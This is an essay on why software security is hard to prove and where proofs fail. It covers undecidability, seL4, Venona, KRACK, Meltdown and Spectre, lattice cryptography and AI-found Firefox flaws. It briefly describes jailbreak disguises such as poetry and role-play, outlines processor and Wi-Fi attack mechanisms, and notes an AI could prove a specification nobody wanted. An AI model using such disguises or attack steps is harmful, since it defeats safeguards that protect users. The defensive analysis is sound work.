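The safety row has the same asymmetry as the halting problem. Anyone who watches an unsafe program long enough will see it open the safe, but a program that has kept the safe closed for a million steps may open it on the next step.

Pérez-Acle illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. The program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an even number that isn't such a sum. The program is therefore harmless if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, so no gatekeeper could certify the program, even though its code is short and contains nothing hidden.

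Confidentiality is harder, because even leaks can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program publishes a 0 immediately if the secret is 0, but only after solving a puzzle if the secret is 1. If the puzzle has no solution, the 0 never appears in the second case, so the program leaks the secret. But an observer can never be sure of this, since the 0 might still appear. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as when two runs publish different first values, but no system of certificates covers every leak.

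Finite observation also can't show whether a system satisfies the response property, which requires that every request eventually get an answer. Ten thousand answered requests don't guarantee an answer to the next one, and a request that has waited a year may still be answered.

According to Pérez-Acle's general theorem, certificates can cover a whole category of visible behaviour only if, for each program in the category, some finite record of what the program did proves that it belongs there, whatever it does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who want checkable rules to require visible actions, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. This makes a rule easier to check but may change what it protects, since a program could publish the statement and then copy the tax returns.

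### What a time limit changes

In practice, operators stop programs that run too long. If the limit is T steps, a gatekeeper can run a program in a sandbox for T steps to decide whether it opens the safe within the limit. The other two rules also become decidable if the number of requests is finite.

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can't always save time by reading a program's code instead of running it in the sandbox. The proof uses a version of Cohen's trick, in which a program runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to act is wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend about the whole time limit on some programs, so in the worst case it is no faster than the sandbox.

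Pérez-Acle built such adversaries for eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the full limit was right about its adversary every time. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden action.

Real computers also have finite memory, which makes safety decidable in principle, because a program that never stops must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But a program with just 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Stepping through them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

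### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

The theorems show that hard programs exist but not how common they are. To measure this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps.

Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost immediately. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

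For confidentiality, lengthening the test reduced wrongful rejections only up to 64 steps. Beyond that, the test still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. These programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so whenever the test stopped, one run had published more than the other.

The safety figures may be slightly too good, because Pérez-Acle left out programs whose true status the analysis couldn't settle, and a program that waits a very long time before opening the safe could easily be one of them. The larger limitation is that attackers don't choose their programs at random. A low error rate on random programs is useful evidence about accidents, but an attacker who knows the test lasts 128 steps can write a program that waits until step 129 to open the safe.

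### An argument from Gödel's theorem

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that some unacceptable prompts will get past any guardrails a company puts around a language model. He bases the argument on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

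Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, about the lengths of programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but most strings of a million random digits need a program about as long as the string. For any n, only finitely many programs have at most n bits, so infinitely many strings need a longer program. Yet if n is large enough, no reliable proof checker can confirm that any particular string needs one.

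This is because a program could search through all strings and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that some string x needs more than n bits, and then print x. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes 20 bits to write down if n is a million. So a program much shorter than n bits would print x, and the accepted proof would be false.

This argument is valid if the checker accepts only true statements. Vassilev applies it to the set of unacceptable prompts, which he argues is infinite because an attacker can always add harmless text to a forbidden request. That claim is reasonable if prompts can have any length.

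But Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and this doesn't follow. The checker can't prove that every program that prints a certain prompt is longer than n bits, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and Chaitin's argument applies to them, yet a simple text search blocks every one. It would be a poor policy, but the theorem is supposed to cover every policy. The search program in Vassilev's proof even has to go through the unacceptable prompts one by one, so the proof assumes that a program can recognise them.

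Vassilev's version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has a further gap. In one of the proof's two cases, programs of at most n bits can print every unacceptable prompt, so the statement that some unacceptable prompt needs a longer program is false. Vassilev counts this case in favour of the theorem because the checker doesn't prove the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove, and this one is false. With a limit on length, a table of every prompt and its correct verdict would also be a perfect filter in principle, though far too big to build.

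Vassilev may still be right that guardrails will keep failing. The paper lists many ways to disguise a harmful request, such as writing it as poetry or as part of a role-play, and recommends that defenders keep looking for new attacks and updating their rules. These attacks are a good reason to follow that advice, but the theorem provides no further reason. Showing that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection would require a separate argument.

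### Checkers that refuse some safe programs

All the valid theorems leave room for a checker that never approves an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem describes when this is good enough. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the set of programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to accept. The gatekeeper needs a set A with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

meaning that A contains everything in O and nothing forbidden. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict and meets both demands exists exactly when an algorithm can decide membership of some such A. If O is all of P, this is impossible for the three rules above. But if the owner needs only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise those by their form and refuse everything else.

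The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, but it addresses a more useful question than whether perfect checking is possible. The owner of the home computer needs the AI assistant to run programs that sort mail and draft replies, not every harmless program.

Programmers use cautious checkers every day. In a language such as Java, a type checker examines a program before it runs and rejects operations on the wrong kind of data, such as multiplying 5 by the word "cat". It rejects the program even if that line would run only when 1 equals 2. Such a program is harmless, but the programmer can easily delete the line.

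Another example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A faulty program there could crash or compromise the whole machine, so the verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. By Pérez-Acle's results, it must also reject infinitely many safe programs, which programmers must rewrite in a form it can verify. The guarantee of safety depends on the verifier itself having no flaws.

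The cruder a cautious checker is, the more safe programs it rejects. Pérez-Acle took every possible program in a small model and tested a very simple checker that accepts a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. The checker accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For a similar confidentiality checker, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. A more careful analysis would accept more safe programs, but the checker would be more complicated and harder to get right.

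Defenders can also protect a system without predicting what a program will do. Hoare's checks on list positions block an invalid access when a program attempts it, and an assistant with no access to the tax returns can't send them to anyone, whatever its code does.

### Proofs about one program

Undecidability doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, even if its safety depends on a hard mathematical problem. Suppose the Goldbach program checked for sums of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, instead of sums of two primes. Numbers such as 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, would then count along with the primes. According to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the best earlier result on this weaker conjecture covered only sufficiently large even numbers and relied on an unproved hypothesis. In September 2026 the AI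 model GPT-6 Astra proved the conjecture for every even number above 2, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed the result. The altered program is therefore provably safe.

A program that opens a safe only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, can be proved secure now that the hypothesis has been proved. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of Anthropic's AI system Claude and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Neither the proof of the hypothesis nor the proof that the program is secure required a method that works for every program.

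A proof of safety is useful only if its formal statement matches what the owner means by "safe". Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows how a formal statement can differ from its intended meaning, using a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. This version replaced an exact equation with a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. The primes 3 and 3 then counted as adding up to every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Six proof-checking programs correctly accepted the proof, because the statement did follow from the rules of arithmetic. But when Karazoupis checked 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, 3 + 3 was the right sum for only one of them.

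## Systems proved secure, and what the proofs assume

People have proved security properties of much larger things than the Goldbach program, including ciphers, Wi-Fi and the core of an operating system. Such a proof can cover every attacker, including those with methods nobody has thought of, but only while its assumptions are true. When proved systems have failed, the cause has usually been a false assumption or a rule that the proof didn't include.

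### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. In binary, the sender compares the message and the key bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, an operation called XOR. The recipient repeats the operation with the same key to get the message back.

| | |
|---|---|
| Message | 1011 |
| Key | 0110 |
| Ciphertext | 1101 |

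An eavesdropper who sees 1101 can't tell which message it hides. The key 0110 gives 1011, but the key 1101 gives 0000 and the key 0010 gives 1111. Each of the 16 possible messages fits exactly one key, and all 16 keys are equally likely.

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy as

P(M|C) = P(M),

where P(M) is the probability that an eavesdropper gives to message M before seeing the ciphertext C, and P(M|C) is the probability afterwards. The one-time pad satisfies this. With n bits, exactly one of the 2ⁿ keys turns M into C, so P(C|M) is 1/2ⁿ for every message, and P(C) is therefore 1/2ⁿ too. Bayes' rule then gives P(M|C) = P(C|M) × P(M) / P(C) = P(M). Nothing in this argument depends on how much computing power the eavesdropper has.

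The key must be completely random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so no design can achieve it with a short key. This makes the pad impractical for most purposes, since the two sides must safely exchange a gigabyte of key before they can exchange a gigabyte of messages.

Perfect secrecy also guarantees only confidentiality. Suppose a message is a payment of 11 dollars, written in binary as 1011. An attacker who flips the first bit of the ciphertext changes the decrypted payment to 0011, or 3 dollars, without knowing the key or the original amount.

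### Keys used twice

If a sender encrypts two messages with the same key, an eavesdropper can XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages. A correct guess at part of one message then reveals the corresponding part of the other, and the eavesdropper can recognise a correct guess because the revealed text makes sense.

Soviet agencies made this mistake in the 1940s. Their clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook and added numbers from a one-time pad. Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how American codebreakers read some of the traffic. They did not seriously try until February 1943 because they believed the system was unbreakable.

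The company that made the KGB's pads printed about 35,000 duplicate pages under pressure from the German advance on Moscow. It sent the copies to widely separated users, which made the reuse harder to spot. In October 1943, a team under Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs that some keys had been used twice. A year later, Genevieve Feinstein worked out that the messages included some unencrypted groups from the key, so two messages with the same group in the same position had used the same page. The codebreakers still had to reconstruct the underlying codebook, and Meredith Gardner didn't read the first message until February 1946.

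They eventually read at least part of about 3,000 messages, out of many thousands, and identified over 200 people connected with Soviet intelligence, some of whom had passed on atomic secrets. Shannon's theorem still holds, because it assumes that nobody uses a key twice. But a Soviet officer in the Washington embassy who trusted the theorem could not check that assumption.

### A kernel with a proof

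Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. Its best-known success is seL4, a microkernel, which is a small operating system kernel that leaves jobs such as running the camera or storing files to ordinary programs. Those programs can use an object, such as a piece of memory, only if they hold a capability, an unforgeable token for that object.

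Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe four versions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification defines what each operation does.
2. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
3. The C code is what programmers wrote by hand, for speed.
4. The binary code is what the processor runs.

For each neighbouring pair, the team proved that the more detailed version can do only what the less detailed one allows. If B stands for the set of things a version can do, then

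B(binary) ⊆ B(C) ⊆ B(executable) ⊆ B(abstract).

So if every behavior the abstract specification allows obeys a rule, the binary obeys it too. This let the team prove integrity on the short abstract specification, which took about seven person-months. They estimate that a direct proof on the C code would have taken ten times as long.

Confidentiality doesn't carry over so easily. Suppose the specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1. A kernel that returns a bit of another program's password would conform, since the result is always 0 or 1, but it would leak the password. The team had to rewrite the specification to remove such choices, which took 18.5 person-months, almost as much work as the confidentiality proof.

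| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code meets the specification | 20.5 |
| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proving that the binary matches the C code | 2 |

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof covered 7,500 of them and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code it covered.

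Klein and colleagues estimated that the kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 a line. Nine of the 20.5 person-years went into general tools and methods, so they expected a second kernel of this kind to cost $127 a line. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for a certification that gives weaker assurance. Dan Geer's dictum that provable security is never affordable is wrong for a program of 10,000 lines. It is more plausible for a system of 30 million lines, which would cost about $3.8 billion at $127 a line, even if the effort grew no faster than the code.

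The verification also uncovered 144 defects in the kernel's C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the hardware used the value 0xFF to signal that no device needed attention, but a line of the kernel checked for zero. Some of the defects could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

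According to the seL4 project's website, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification since the team finished the correctness proof in 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proofs did not cover. The project is reporting on its own work, but the claim would be easy to refute if it were false, since the code is public and one bug would be enough. The comparison between verified and unverified code is also fairly good, because the same programmers wrote both.

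### What the seL4 team assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where a fault could still occur. The main ones are:

- **Hardware:** the processor works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines written directly in the processor's own instructions are correct.
- **Boot code:** about 1,200 lines that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
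- **Other devices:** a network card or disk controller that can write to memory by itself does not overwrite the kernel.
- **Timing:** programs do not learn secrets from how long things take. Only the confidentiality proof needs this assumption, and the team knows that it is false.

The team also assumes that the proof checker is correct, but considers an error there much less likely than a fault in the items above. The team says that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute", because no model captures every channel through which information might travel.

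A list like this is useful even though it has gaps. An ordinary kernel depends on millions of lines of code being right, and nobody can say which ones. An seL4 user who wants more assurance can have someone review the 1,200 lines of boot code. The user also has to configure the system correctly, because the kernel will enforce even a configuration that gives two programs access to each other's memory.

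### Attacks on a rebuilt helicopter

A kernel isn't much use by itself, so DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for a test on whole vehicles in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, report on two of the vehicles, a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional testers first attacked the original software. They broke into the quadcopter in several ways and into the helicopter in less than an hour.

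The engineers then rebuilt the software in stages. The helicopter has a mission computer, which handles the radio and the camera, and a flight computer, which steers. They installed seL4 on the mission computer to separate its programs into partitions. They rewrote critical parts in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors, and generated much of the remaining code from a model they had analysed. The flight computer kept a commercial operating system without a proof like seL4's. The engineers accepted this because attackers could reach that computer only through the mission computer.

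The red team had the source code, the binaries and all the design documents. It had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and failed, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera's partition, as if it had already broken into the camera software. The team couldn't get out of the partition or disrupt anything else. It failed again during a flight with two test pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

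These are impressive results, especially since the attackers started with far more information than most criminals would have. But DARPA goes too far in writing that the mathematics guaranteed the outcome. For example, the tool that assembled the final software was mostly unverified. The red team was more careful in its own report, calling the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". The trial also can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the engineers introduced partitions, a safer language and verified code together.

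Cofer and colleagues excluded two attacks from the start. Anyone can jam a radio link, so they could not guarantee that commands would arrive. They also let an authorised user issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, so someone who steals that user's credentials can do the same. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that the checks on incoming messages stop only malformed ones, and describes an attack that threatens vehicles protected by the HACMS approach alone. A verified kernel would have a similar limit on the home computer. It could keep the AI assistant away from the tax returns, but it couldn't stop the assistant from sending an email the owner didn't want if the assistant had permission to send it.

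### Secrets that leak through time

In January 2018 several groups of researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks on the processors in most of the world's computers. Both exploit the fact that a processor works ahead. When it has to wait for something, it guesses what comes next, carries on, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. Meltdown, which worked on nearly all Intel processors of the time, reads a secret byte from the kernel's memory like this:

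1. The attacker's program asks for the byte, which it has no permission to read.
2. Before the processor finishes checking the permission, it uses the byte's value to choose one of 256 memory locations and loads that location.
3. The check fails, and the processor discards the byte. But the chosen location stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
4. The program times a read of each of the 256 locations. The fastest one reveals the byte.

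Spectre makes a victim's program leak data. Hoare's check that a list position is valid doesn't prevent this. An attacker can supply valid positions until the processor predicts that the next one will also be valid, then supply an invalid one. The processor reads past the end of the list before the check finishes, and the data it read leaves a trace in the cache.

Processor manuals define which values end up in memory, but not how long each step takes. The chips affected by Meltdown and Spectre mostly got those values right. A confidentiality proof based on the manual can therefore remain valid while an attacker works out a secret, such as a password, by measuring timing. The seL4 team had excluded timing from its confidentiality proof years earlier, so the two attacks didn't refute it.

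The seL4 researchers are now trying to extend their proofs to cover timing. Sison (2026) describes a hardware obstacle found in an earlier study by Ge. To stop one program from learning about another, a kernel has to clear everything the other left behind in the processor. None of the x86 and Arm processors in that study could clear all of it, and some couldn't switch off the features responsible either. No kernel can close those timing channels until manufacturers add instructions for clearing the rest.

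### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a laptop joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, which showed how to decrypt traffic anyway. Their attack, known as KRACK, affected practically every Wi-Fi device.

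The laptop installs the key when it receives the third message, then confirms with the fourth. If the confirmation doesn't arrive, the access point resends the third message. An attacker within radio range can cause this by blocking the confirmation. Many devices responded by reinstalling the same key, which reset the counter that numbers their packets.

Wi-Fi encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter. Once the counter restarted, the device encrypted new packets with a stream it had already used, so the attacker could compare two messages encrypted with the same stream, much as the Venona codebreakers had.

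Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that their attack doesn't contradict the 2005 proof, because the attacker never learns the key. The proof covered how devices agree on a key, but didn't model when a device should install it. Manufacturers fixed the problem with an update that stops a device from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020, after the attack was known, Cas Cremers and colleagues added the counters to a formal model and proved that the repaired protocol resists such attacks.

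### Bugs at the edge of verified code

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that let several computers keep consistent copies of the same data. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers reviewed and tested the systems and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results.

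| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |

They found no bugs in the protocols the computers use to agree with one another, which are notoriously hard to get right and were the main subject of the proofs. The connecting code failed because its programmers had made mistaken assumptions about other software, such as how the operating system handles large messages.

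Sixteen bugs in three research prototypes can't establish a failure rate for verified software in general, but they do suggest where to look for more bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed at these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 automatically. If most of the remaining bugs in a verified system are in a small part of it, testing the whole system would be wasteful.

### Problems that cryptographers assume are hard

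Most encryption on the internet uses short keys, so it can't have Shannon's perfect secrecy. Cryptographers instead prove something weaker, called a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the cipher quickly could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. The cipher is safe if the problem is hard, but the evidence that it is hard is usually only a long record of failed attempts to solve it. Schneier made the same point about ciphers.

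One such problem is learning with errors. Someone picks secret numbers, say 2 and 5, and publishes sums that involve them, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. For example, 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 is 26, which leaves 9. School algebra would recover the secret from a few exact sums, so the person adds a small random error and publishes 10 instead of 9. With hundreds of secret numbers, the usual algebra combines the errors until they hide the answer. The problem is equivalent to finding certain points in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions.

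The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has based two standards on problems of this family, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both are meant to resist quantum computers, which could break most older systems for the same tasks. To keep keys small, both use structured lattices, in which a few numbers determine many of the equations. Cryptographers knew that an attacker might be able to exploit this structure.

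On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that does. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, describes the algorithm's running time in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) as n^O(log n) for structured lattices of fixed rank, where n is the size of each structured component and the rank is the number of components. This grows far more slowly than the exponential times of earlier attacks, so once n is large, increasing it further adds much less security than people had believed.

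The formula is little help in judging the current standards, because the O stands for an unstated multiplier in the exponent, and here it is enormous. Without that multiplier, n = 256 would give 256⁸, since the logarithm of 256 to base 2 is 8. That equals 2⁶⁴, a number that might sound feasible. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer and are already far from feasible. The standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising the rank, so the speed-up for large n doesn't apply directly.

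Ryan (2026) likewise concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. CIRG expects someone to improve the algorithm soon and can't say whether the improvements will matter in practice. The panel also finds the results reassuring, because Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems with unstructured lattices and strengthened the theory behind them. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them.

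Other assumptions have been weakened or refuted this year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes a much faster attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. A researcher found the attack with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns puzzles in which on-off switches must be set to satisfy a list of rules, each of which requires at least one of three named switches to be in the right position. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest such puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of switches. CIRG notes that researchers have already used the refutation to devise slightly faster non-quantum attacks on structured lattices.

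Systems already in use may be at greater risk than the new standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported a 2 December announcement by US agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and didn't name the systems. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a great many websites and messages, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He presents this as reading between the lines, and nobody has confirmed it.

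CIRG recommends combining schemes that depend on different problems, so that an attacker has to solve both, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a scheme quickly. These measures help when an assumption fails. An owner can learn from a reduction which problem to watch, but only if the reduction is correct. According to a paper quoted in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), AI models found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, another encryption scheme. A proof checker is designed to catch such errors before publication.

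### Proofs written by AI

Few programs have proofs, mainly because proofs have been expensive, and AI is likely to make them cheaper. Language models make mistakes, but that matters less here than in most uses, because a checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 formal specifications and tested whether language models could write programs and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but only 27% in Lean. Those results are more than a year old, and length is now less of an obstacle. Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 35 times as long as all the seL4 proofs and specifications were in 2014.

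Most of the benchmark's programs were short exercises. A more realistic case is zlib, a compression library that a huge number of programs use. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude write a Lean version of it and prove that decompressing compressed data always returns the original.

Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, then fed the program large amounts of malformed input. The verified compression code did not fail, but Gopinathan found two bugs in unverified code. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program needs. The other crashed the part of the program that reads archive files. Nine years earlier, Fonseca and colleagues had also found most of their bugs in unverified code.

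The zlib theorem is also weaker than it sounds. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it, as long as the decompressor did nothing either. Morrison's version does compress, but the theorem doesn't require it to, so a person has to confirm that by running tests or reading the code. An AI system that writes the program, the specification and the proof could easily produce a valid proof that the program meets a specification nobody wanted.

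People have a few ways to check a specification. The seL4 team tests code it has already verified, to see whether the specification matches what developers expect. It also proves simpler statements about the specification, such as that no program can change data without authorisation. Readers can compare these statements with their own idea of security more easily than they can compare thousands of lines of specification.

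Outside experts can do some of this work too. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI asked the computer scientist Ryan Williams to lead the checking and release of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. The proof had already passed Lean's check, but Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, and the group rewrote it before publication. They plan to hold an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and another in person in 2027.

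Few programs will get that much attention from the people best placed to judge them. For seL4, writing the abstract specification took about four person-months, while the proofs specific to the kernel took 11 person-years. Even if AI did all of the proving, someone would still have to spend those four person-months deciding what the kernel should do, or carefully check a specification that an AI system had written.

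## Counts of software flaws, and whether they run out

Most software has not been proved free of vulnerabilities, and its makers look for them and repair them one at a time. If a program contains a fixed number of vulnerabilities and each repair removes one, enough searching would leave none, even without a proof. Whether this can happen depends on how many flaws there are, how quickly people find them and how quickly programmers add new ones.

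### Two studies of ageing code

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla looked for signs that programs were running out of undiscovered flaws. He used ICAT, a public database of vulnerabilities run by NIST, and dated each flaw from the release of the earliest version it affected. He then counted how many flaws people found as programs aged, grouping the flaws by the year they were introduced and, in a separate analysis, by operating system for four systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. The counts should have fallen with age if flaws were running out, but he found no clear decline, and the data were compatible with a constant rate of discovery.

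He concluded that hunting for flaws and publishing them might do little good. Repairing a flaw helps only if an attacker would otherwise have found it, and attackers can learn from the announcement how to break into computers that haven't been repaired.

A year later Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, through the code's change history to find when each one entered the code. About 62% were already in the version the study started from. There was strong statistical evidence that people reported these old flaws at a falling rate, but the decline was slow. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the old flaws, and the other 38% of the vulnerabilities arrived with later code.

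Ozment and Schechter had better data, because vulnerability databases often list the wrong versions as affected, but they studied only one system, whose developers care unusually strongly about security. Neither study measured how hard people were searching, so a falling count could also mean that searchers had lost interest in old code, or that their tools had found all they could.

### The Firefox record

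A much larger test of this began in 2026, when Mozilla started searching the code of its Firefox browser with AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned the code for two weeks. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, 22 of which turned out to be vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. That is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws Mozilla repaired in 2025, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues' *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (2026).

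Two months later, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A follow-up post, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, reports 423 security fixes in total for April. Besides those 271, outsiders reported 41 of the flaws and Mozilla's staff found the other 111. The staff found about a third of their 111 by older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes.

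The autumn figures have caused some confusion. Firefox 159, released on 27 October, repaired 167 vulnerabilities, and TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credited all of them to OpenAI's tools. On 5 November OpenAI gave a figure of 81 for its model GPT-6 Cyber. These numbers count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 22 | Flaws from the Claude Opus 4.6 scan, repaired in Firefox 148 |
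| 271 | Flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview, repaired in Firefox 150 |
| 423 | All security fixes in April's releases, whoever found the flaws |
| 167 | All vulnerabilities listed for Firefox 159, whoever found them |
| 81 | Previously unknown, high-severity flaws that OpenAI found with GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI did not find all 167 flaws, because one came from researchers at Epoch AI, who had used a Chinese model to attack Firefox. The 81 is also not a count for Firefox 159 or for November alone. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), the advisory for the release of 13 October, already credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with reporting at least six flaws, alongside others found by Mozilla's staff and independent researchers. The two numbers cover different severities, too. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) breaks the 167 down into 108 high, 52 moderate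 and 7 low, whereas Mozilla rated all 81 of OpenAI's finds high, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Besides the 81, OpenAI showed that 30 flaws Mozilla already knew about were more serious than people had thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026).

None of these figures is a count of ways to break into a computer. Mozilla usually rates a flaw as high severity because of the kind of crash it causes, without building an exploit. Firefox also runs each website's code in a sandbox, so one flaw is rarely enough to break into the computer.

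### "The defects are finite"

In its announcement, Mozilla boldly concluded from April's results that "the defects are finite" and that people are entering a world where they can find them all. Until then, Mozilla had considered zero exploits an unrealistic goal and had tried to make exploits too expensive for most attackers, much as Gaynor and Green recommend.

Mozilla argues that excellent human researchers could find flaws that automated tools missed, but only after weeks or months of work. This favoured attackers, who could put all that work into a single flaw. Mozilla says that Mythos Preview closes this gap between people and machines, since its staff have found no kind of flaw that people can find and the model can't. They also haven't seen the model find a flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla takes this as a sign that stronger models won't uncover entirely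 new kinds of flaw, because programmers built Firefox in separate parts that people can reason about.

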